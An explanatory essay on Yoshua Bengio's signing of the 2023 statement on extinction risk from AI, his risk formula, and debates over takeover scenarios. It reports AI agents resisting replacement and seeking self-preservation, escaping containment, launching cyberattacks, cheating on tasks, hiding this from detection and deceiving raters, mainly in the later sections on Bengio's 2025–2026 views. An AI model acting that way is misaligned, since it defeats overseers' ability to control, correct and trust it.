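# Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 Statement on Extinction Risk from AI

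## What does the statement say, and what did Bengio put his name to?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed it by then, and Yoshua Bengio's name was second on the list.

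Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. He did much of the early work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered artificial neural networks that chatbots such as ChatGPT depend on. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Yoshua Bengio*, he is now the most cited living scientist in any field.

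The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

### One sentence in place of a letter

The idea came from David Krueger, who had studied under Bengio in Montreal and in 2023 was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. Krueger later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated the risk of extinction as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it. He proposed a single sentence so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote the text, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

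Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, deliberately left policy out. He told the New York Times that a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also told Fortune that with longer texts "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Longer texts do lose signatories, because people sign a letter only if they can accept every clause. If a letter made ten demands, and each put off a tenth of the people who had accepted everything before it, about 35 percent of the original group would still be willing to sign. But without any demands, the signatures show support for very little beyond the one sentence.

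CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Copies of this pause letter got out early, and the organisers conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that some people had maliciously added names to the list. These included Xi Jinping's and LeCun's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'...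 Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. CAIS checked the names on its own statement, which took time. One commenter on the launch post *Statement on AI Extinction*, on the forum LessWrong, complained that people who had signed could not find themselves on the list, and someone who was helping CAIS replied that a team was still working through the names.

CAIS wrote on the signature page that it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Worried researchers might have learned from an anonymous survey that others were worried too. With a public list of verified names, each of them can also see that all the others have seen it, so none of them has reason to fear being the only one to speak.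 For this purpose, the names mattered at least as much as the wording. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues held such fears.

### Who signed

Hinton's name came first on the list of signatories, followed by Bengio's. Close behind were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who each headed a leading AI company. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed, and The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) reported 38 signatories from Google DeepMind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed too, as did Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the standard one on deep learning with Bengio.

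CAIS also sought signatories outside computer science, among people who had spent their careers on other large dangers. Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, signed, as did the climate scientist Alan Robock. The writer Bill McKibben, who had warned the public about global warming in 1989, told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that after the world failed to heed early climate warnings, it seemed smart to think through the dangers of AI in advance. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

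LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Neither did anyone else in Meta's leadership, as CAIS pointed out in its press release. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the two most famous signatories of the pause letter, did not sign either. One LessWrong commenter thought the most important absentee was Andrew Ng, who had taught machine learning to a great many people.

### What the 22 words commit a signatory to

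The statement is a claim about what people should prioritize. To sign it honestly, a person has to believe that the risk of extinction is real enough to matter and that work could reduce it, which rules out anyone who thinks the chance is negligible or the outcome already settled. The statement still leaves a great deal open, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day it appeared that it did not say what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or whose job that is.

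The number of signatures doesn't indicate how likely the signatories think extinction is. One signatory might put the chance of extinction this century at one in two and another at one in a thousand, and both could sincerely sign. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, and many global priorities involve smaller expected losses.

The statement also gives no date for when AI might become dangerous, so people who expect dangerous systems in five years and people who expect them in fifty can both sign it. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying that GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed such dangers, and compared the signatories to nuclear physicists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

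The wording is just as vague about how AI might cause extinction. A signatory might be thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, or of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Krueger told O'Brien, "I'm not wedded to some particular kind of risk," though he thought extinction from out-of-control systems had historically been the most controversial kind.

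The statement is compatible with very different remedies, and its signatories disagreed widely about them, as they still do. Altman favoured licences for the makers of the largest models and an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy, while his company kept building AI. Krueger has since told the Canadian committee that one simple way to stop the race to superintelligent AI would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

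The word "alongside" puts AI on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank them. A city council can make flood defences a priority alongside schools without believing that the two deserve equal money, or that a flood would do as much harm as a generation without schooling.

At least one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, based his whole reading on this part of the sentence. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, was a risk to take seriously without panic, and that society could surely spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

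Schneier was wrong going by the statement's plain wording, which is about mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" and no milder harm. But he reads carefully for a living, and if he could sign under that impression, others may have too, though we can't tell how many from one case. That is a reason to treat the list as good evidence that several hundred prominent people wanted AI risk taken seriously, and somewhat weaker evidence that each of them believed in extinction risk.

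### How the headlines went further

Schneier was surprised by the press coverage, and he had some reason to be. Roose reported that the signatories thought AI should be considered a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The Spokesman-Review, reprinting a Washington Post story, had "on par with nukes" in its headline. Both phrases compare the size of the dangers, which the statement does not do.

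The comparison also appeared in the press release from CAIS, the organisation that collected the signatures. The release was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and in it CAIS's director, Hendrycks, called for the "same level of effort" on AI that the world had put into reducing nuclear risk. The headline is about the size of the risk and Hendrycks's comment is about resources, and someone could dispute either claim and still accept the statement. The signatories had agreed only to the statement's 22 words, but a reader who learned of it through the news would have had trouble telling those words apart from what CAIS had added.

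### The pause letter beside it

Bengio had already signed a much more specific document, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He co-signed it on 29 March 2023, two months before the statement, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and his name comes first among its prominent signatories. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to step in if the companies would not pause themselves. Six months later, anyone could check whether the pause had happened, and it had not. The statement can't be checked in the same way, because a government or a company can call extinction risk a priority and then do almost anything.

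That difference explains most of the changes between the two lists. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but it does drop the call for a pause.

Someone who thought the danger was serious could reasonably refuse to sign the pause letter, if they thought its remedy was badly designed, and still sign the statement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, did both. He set out his reservations about the letter in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* when the letter appeared. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, and could imagine advanced systems one day needing safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. But he asked why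 the signatories had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when it was safe to start again, and whether the same reasoning would have halted the printing press.

Someone could also consistently want a pause because of disinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies, yet think talk of extinction far-fetched. Aaronson mentions a colleague of roughly this kind, a long-time sceptic about AI doom who signed the pause letter because OpenAI's releases kept making academic safety research obsolete before researchers could finish it. The colleague thought a six-month pause would at least let researchers write up their work on GPT-4.

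Bengio signed both the pause letter and the statement, as did Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI. Bengio's support for the pause did not imply support for the statement, which centred on human extinction. *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, in which he explained why he backed the pause, dealt more with disinformation and concentrated power than with extinction. Asked about co-signatories whose political views opposed his own, he replied that signing an open letter on one subject does not bind a person to everything else the other signatories have said. By that rule, signing the statement did not commit Bengio to Altman's plans for regulation or to the headline on the press release.

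## What reasons has Bengio given for signing, and how has his view changed?

On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, the broadcaster Amy Goodman asked Bengio why he had signed it. He replied, in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, that using ChatGPT had prompted him to change his mind in the previous few months. He used to think that machines would need many more decades, if not centuries, to reach human-level intelligence, but now thought they might be only a few years away. After that, he said, a single small organisation, terrorist group or army that used the technology without the right safeguards could cause a catastrophe for humanity.

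Bengio was surprised partly because ChatGPT's methods differed little from those he had known a few years earlier. Most of the progress had come from more data, more engineering and larger systems, so he thought further growth could bring more surprises. He was not afraid of the chatbots of the day, and later that month he told the New York Times that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk.

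He gave a more careful estimate in June 2023 in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imagined sceptic. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, which meant between 2028 and 2043. He called this a 95 percent confidence interval, but it is best read as a rough judgement. In the same text he allowed that superhuman AI might take "many more decades", and two months later he gave the same range with 90 percent confidence.

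### From possible to dangerous

Bengio set out the core of his argument eight days before the statement, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He starts from the premise that human brains are biological machines. If so, people who worked out the principles behind human intelligence could build a computer with the same abilities. Bengio thinks that anyone who rejects this must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence and consciousness come down to computation. His argument depends only on the claim about intelligence, because someone can doubt that a computer could be conscious and still accept that it could plan and persuade better than people can.

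He then argues that a machine that learned as well as a human would soon know more than any human. Many copies of a digital system can run at once and pool what they learn by exchanging the numbers that store a neural network's knowledge. People have to pass on most of what they know through language, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Bengio told Goodman that a person would have to read non-stop for 10,000 years to get through what AI systems already read on the internet.

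Such a machine would be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goals, and developers already know how to build systems that pursue goals. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results so that it produces them more often. Bengio describes several ways this could lead to what he calls a rogue AI. In the simplest, a person who wants to kill many people tells a powerful AI to do it. An AI could also do great harm that nobody intended. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI with almost any goal, so it might pursue both without anyone asking it to. Competing armies and companies also have a reason to give their systems more autonomy, if autonomous systems perform better.

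Bengio compares this misalignment, the gap between what people intend and what an AI pursues, to the behaviour of corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from them but can't easily write that down as a rule, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some then find loopholes or lobby for better laws, and the more powerful ones are better at both. Governments have restrained corporations with antitrust and environmental laws, which makes the comparison somewhat reassuring. Bengio answers that corporations need people to carry out their plans, while an AI might be cleverer than the largest corporation without needing people to act for it.

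He also thinks nobody knows how to guarantee control over such a system. Two decades of research on AI safety had not solved the problem, and users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. Bengio concludes from all this that someone could build a rogue AI once the principles of superhuman intelligence are known, though he concedes that this does not mean anyone will.

Bengio relies on precaution to argue that the possibility of extinction is a reason to act. In the FAQ, the sceptic suggests ignoring extinction because it is so uncertain. Bengio replies that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely". He argues that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, people should work on the details, and that the size of the possible harm makes this worth doing even if the odds are low.

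But precautions can be dangerous too. The sceptic also worries that a government could use the fear of extinction to justify constant surveillance of everyone. Bengio shares this worry, and adds that authoritarian governments would manage AI badly because nobody could correct their mistakes. So people who accept the need for precaution still have to decide how much to give up for it, which depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

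### A formula for the risk

Bengio did not offer a number of his own in the FAQ. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

- **PA** is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **PB** is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
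- **PC** is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- **PD** is the chance that existing defences will protect us even if someone does either of those things.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle part is the chance that at least one person misuses such an AI or makes a misaligned one. It equals 1 minus the product of the chances that each of these events does not happen.

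If a reader answers 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle part is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, and the whole product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 percent. If the reader has more faith in our defences and raises PD from 0.8 to 0.95, a fairly small change, the risk falls to a quarter of that, 1.75 percent. The formula also treats deliberate misuse and accidental misalignment as independent, which they may not be, but this matters less. With the first set of answers, the risk would stay between 5 and 9 percent however the two were related.

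Bengio notes that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. In the example, if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble, cutting the number of users to a thousandth lowers the middle part from 70 percent to about 0.12 percent, and the whole risk from 7 percent to about 0.012 percent. The reduction is this large only if the remaining users are no more dangerous than those who lose access. Armies, which were among the users Bengio had warned Goodman about, would probably keep their access.

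When several experts answer, Bengio recommends multiplying each expert's probabilities together and then averaging the results. He doesn't explain why, but an example with two experts shows the reason. Suppose a pessimist gives a 0.9 chance that superhuman AI arrives, 0.9 that someone then misuses it or makes a misaligned one, and 0.9 that our defences fail. An optimist says 0.1 each time. The pessimist's risk is about 73 percent and the optimist's is 0.1 percent, so the average is 36.5 percent. Averaging the answers first would give 0.5 for each question and a risk of only 12.5 percent. That figure is based on probabilities neither expert gave, and it obscures the possibility that the pessimist is right on all three questions. If the experts who expected superhuman AI soonest also had the most faith in our defences, multiplying the averages could instead make the risk look too high.

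These figures are all for catastrophe, which in the FAQ includes severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as mass death. The statement is about extinction, so a signatory who wanted to use the formula would also have to estimate what fraction of catastrophes would kill everyone. If that fraction were one in ten, a 7 percent risk of catastrophe would mean a 0.7 percent risk of extinction.

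### Would people have strong AI of their own?

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which had summarised the essay on rogue AI, pointed out a gap in the argument. By the time someone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI too, so the rogue system would have to defeat those systems as well as humanity as it was in 2023. In the commenter's experience, this was the most common objection among sceptics who accept that human-level AI is possible.

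The objection concerns PD, the formula's term for the chance that our defences hold. Bengio worded it to cover only "existing defensive measures", so a strict reading excludes any defences that people later build with the help of AI. Anyone who expects those defences to be good will think the formula overstates the risk.

Bengio agreed in the FAQ that many safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, but said people would first have to learn how to make them safe. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which one developer finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge computing resources that already exist, and ends up with a system far more intelligent than any other. For a while nobody else would have anything to match it, and safety would depend on how careful that developer was.

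In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) later gave a reason to expect such a jump. He considered an AI as good at AI research as the best few people in a leading laboratory. Training it would take tens of thousands of specialised chips, but the company could then use those chips to run many copies at once, which would do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers. The first company to build such an AI might get far ahead of its competitors very quickly.

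This reply is good if a single developer gets far ahead. If several developers stay within a few months of each other, the objection still largely holds, although the defenders still need AI they can trust. As the commenter also acknowledged, even a small lead might be enough if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending.

### The "lost" headline and a change of mind

Bengio also spoke about his worries in more personal terms. The day after the statement appeared, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost," and then that one has to keep going and discuss the problem with others. Other outlets repeated the quotation, including Fortune, where Pringle (2023) used it in the headline of *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*.

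In August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied ever making such a statement to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. The BBC had also quoted part of that remark, and it kept both the headline and the "lost" quotation in a version of the article from two weeks later. He may have agreed with a word the interviewer suggested, but it's hard to say who was right without the recording.

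In the August essay, Bengio described how he changed his mind. He had known the argument about losing control of superhuman AI for years. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its warning intellectually. But human-level AI seemed so distant that he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, and if it worked, it could help close the gap that had made him feel safe.

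Between 2019 and 2023, Bengio changed his mind mainly about how soon the danger might come. He already knew the reasons for thinking that superhuman AI could be dangerous. This affects how much weight his signature should carry, because he is one of the best-placed people in the world to judge how fast deep learning is improving. But whether society could defend itself depends on many other things, and he wrote in the FAQ that answering his four questions takes expertise well beyond AI.

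Bengio also suggested that so many of his colleagues disagreed with him partly because researchers find it painful to think that their life's work might do great harm, and so look for reassuring arguments. He thought of his 20-month-old grandson and sometimes wished he could brush the thoughts of harm away. But people who have publicly changed their minds can also become attached to their new view, and Bengio included himself when he asked both sides to look for bias in their own thinking.

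### What he says has already happened

In 2023 Bengio could point to very little misbehaviour by AI systems. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* he wrote that highly dangerous systems beyond human control "do not currently exist". In the FAQ he wrote that training might lead chatbots to deceive people and that a drive for self-preservation might emerge.

By 2025 he was saying that researchers had seen such behaviour. He said in the Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025) that scientific evidence had mounted in the previous six months of AI systems lying, cheating, hacking and trying to preserve themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that he gave this evidence as his reason for launching a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025. LawZero is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely an answer is to be correct and act as a check on AI agents, systems that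 carry out tasks by themselves. Bengio had already argued in 2023 that the safest AI would understand the world but have no goals in it.

That October he told the Wall Street Journal about experiments in which an AI had to choose between its assigned goals and a human life, and sometimes chose its goals. Such experiments show what a system can do when researchers leave it only bad options, but much less about how often it would do so in normal use. In the same interview, Bengio said he expected major risks in five to ten years, possibly sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). That meant roughly 2030 to 2035, within the range he had given in 2023 for superhuman AI. The two forecasts are about different things, but they don't suggest that his timetable had moved much.

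He also said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable. This is a limit on the risk he would tolerate, not an estimate of it. The limit is strict, because with the earlier answers for the other three terms of his formula, our defences would have to hold more than 97 percent of the time to meet it. He did not say what society should be willing to give up to meet it.

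His language became much stronger in September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called them "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he wrote that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection while doing it. He said they had also worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. He linked to sources including OpenAI's account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an investigation of that incident by the evaluation group METR.

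Bengio traces this behaviour to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, and because people who write usually have goals, it also picks up patterns of pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. A model can score well by telling raters what they want to hear or hiding information from them. When several agents have overlapping goals, they can do better by communicating and working together.

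He presents these explanations as hypotheses. If a model resists replacement mainly because it imitates stories about people who want to survive, developers might fix much of the problem by changing its training data. If it resists because staying in operation helps with almost any task, the problem should get worse as models get better at planning. Bengio takes the second possibility seriously enough to warn that the misbehaviour could worsen unless companies change how they train their most advanced models.

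On 16 September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and named autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour, but he also described the future as "uncertain and debated".

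In 2023, Bengio could only argue that AI agents might deceive people, escape containment and carry out coordinated attacks. He now treats these as things they have done. These incidents support his claim that developers can't reliably control what they build. They provide much less evidence about whether a more capable system could defeat every defence, which his argument needs to get from misbehaviour to extinction. He expects capabilities to keep growing. CBS News ran its November 2026 interview with him under the title *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

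## Does extinction from AI belong beside pandemics and nuclear war?

The statement only lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but people who defend the list often mean more. They may mean that AI could do as much harm, that an AI disaster is about as likely, or that governments could control AI much as they control nuclear weapons. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

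### How much harm AI could do

The dispute over whether AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war is about whether AI could kill everyone. If it could, the harm would be at least as large as that of a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would probably leave survivors.

In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio argues that a technology's danger depends on how powerful it is, how much it acts on its own, and how many people can access it. Nuclear weapons are immensely powerful, but bomb material is hard to obtain and very few people can operate the weapons. Anyone can download software, and people can instruct a chatbot without knowing how to program. Unlike a bomb, a superhuman AI might also build smarter versions of itself.

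Access is the weakest of these points, because training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. But copying a model is much easier than training one, so someone who steals a trained model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can make as many copies as the available computers will run.

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find such a scenario. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear weapons,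 engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and counted only disasters that would leave no survivors.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would send up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. Billions might die, but some people would survive.

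Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to spare one person in two million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100 percent of people, but isolated communities would shut themselves off. The AI would then have to reach them after most of the people who ran its power stations had died. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

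The climate scenario was the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND's researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

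For any of this to work, Vermeer writes, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This makes some of Bengio's examples less likely to end in extinction. An AI that killed people as a means to another goal, such as fixing the climate, might have little reason to hunt down the last few thousand.

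The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control of a society this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

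This is a serious gap in the RAND study, which tested whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist. But the Rotterdam example is about surrender, so it makes loss of control look easier without showing that an AI in control would want everyone dead. The Observatory also concedes that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario.

### Three risks that overlap

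Two of RAND's three methods, pandemics and nuclear war, are also the dangers that the statement lists beside AI. An AI might help someone design a pathogen, or feed false data to the officers who decide whether to launch missiles. The methods can also reinforce each other. According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, a pathogen might not need to be more than 99 percent lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

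The three risks are therefore not independent, and adding them up counts some disasters twice. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 6 percent and the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 5 percent. If both figures include a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that someone starts with AI, the combined risk is about 9 percent, not 11.

The overlap also makes it easier to decide what to do. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether or not an AI was behind an attack, so even a government that doubted everything Bengio says about rogue AI would have good reasons to take them.

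### No precedent and no clear mechanism

Some of the most detailed objections came from Mila, Bengio's own institute. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued that extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely. Three of the four belong to Mila, and the other works at Google. They write that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI currently does none of these. It depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent AI would presumably want to keep us alive. It could do without us only after someone had automated everything from mining to chip factories, which would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

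They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out were surely more intelligent than plants. Bengio had used the comparison they reject, pointing to other hominids and to more than 900 species that have gone extinct in the past 500 years, often because people were pursuing other goals. The plant example is a good argument against the view that intelligence decides everything, but it isn't reassuring. If plants can cause a mass extinction without any goals, superior intelligence isn't necessary for one, and Bengio notes that even a virus could destroy humanity.

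The better argument is that AI depends on people, though that may not always be true. In September 2026 Bengio told AFP that in the longer term AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, according to The Korea Times. Vermeer also treats an AI's ability to survive without people as a condition for extinction. So Bengio and his critics largely agree about what an AI would need, but disagree about whether people would notice in time and stop. A fully automated supply chain would be hard to miss, but an AI hiding its intentions might be much harder to spot, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to keep automating.

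Bengio has been less convincing when people ask exactly how the disaster would happen. When the journalist David Remnick asked him for a specific scenario in a 2023 interview for WNYC Studios, Bengio described Auto-GPT, a program that made ChatGPT pursue a goal and set its own sub-goals. That explains how a chatbot becomes an agent, but not how the agent would then cause human extinction. With a nuclear war, by contrast, scientists can work out the blast, the fallout and the effect on harvests.

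Bengio replies in the FAQ that people can prepare for a danger without knowing its exact form. The global rules on biological agents, for example, do not depend on which pathogen an attacker might use. This is a good reason to monitor and test AI systems now, but it doesn't show that extinction is more likely. People should also be less sure of any estimate, high or low, when the mechanism is vague.

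### How likely it is

Comparing probabilities is harder, partly because another pandemic this century is close to certain, while one that kills everyone is extremely unlikely. Extinction from AI is far less probable than another pandemic, but it may well be more likely than extinction from either disease or nuclear war.

Forecasters have tended to think that extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Specialists on the other risks gave 1 percent for engineered pathogens and about 0.5 percent for nuclear war. Forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions gave much lower figures, including 0.38 percent for AI, but they also ranked AI first. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so these figures are better evidence of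 how informed people rank the dangers than of how large each one is.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. A disaster with one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording affected the answers. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so 5 percent is not an estimate of extinction alone.

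By November 2026 researchers seemed more worried about the pace of development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour this because of lost jobs or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely. Some insiders do think extinction is a substantial risk. In September, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance above one in ten, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

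In July 2023, Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20 percent. He based this partly on an even chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. The figure is for catastrophe, so his estimate for extinction would presumably be lower.

LeCun is at the other end of the range. In 2024 he put the risk below 0.01 percent, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. He had earlier called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He also told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. On this view, people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and machines did not evolve that way. Bengio replies that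 an AI could seek survival and power without an instinct for either, because both are useful for almost any goal.

LeCun has also argued that if AI turns out to be dangerous, people won't build it. Bengio counters with the example of the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

Bengio and LeCun argued in public several times in 2023. At the Munk Debate in Toronto that June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun and Mitchell won because audience support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent.

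Bengio and LeCun were closer on when human-level AI might arrive than the headlines suggested. According to *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event, LeCun accepted that it might arrive in 5 to 20 years, but thought it would not come from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported that the two argued again on Facebook in October, after LeCun asked experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up.

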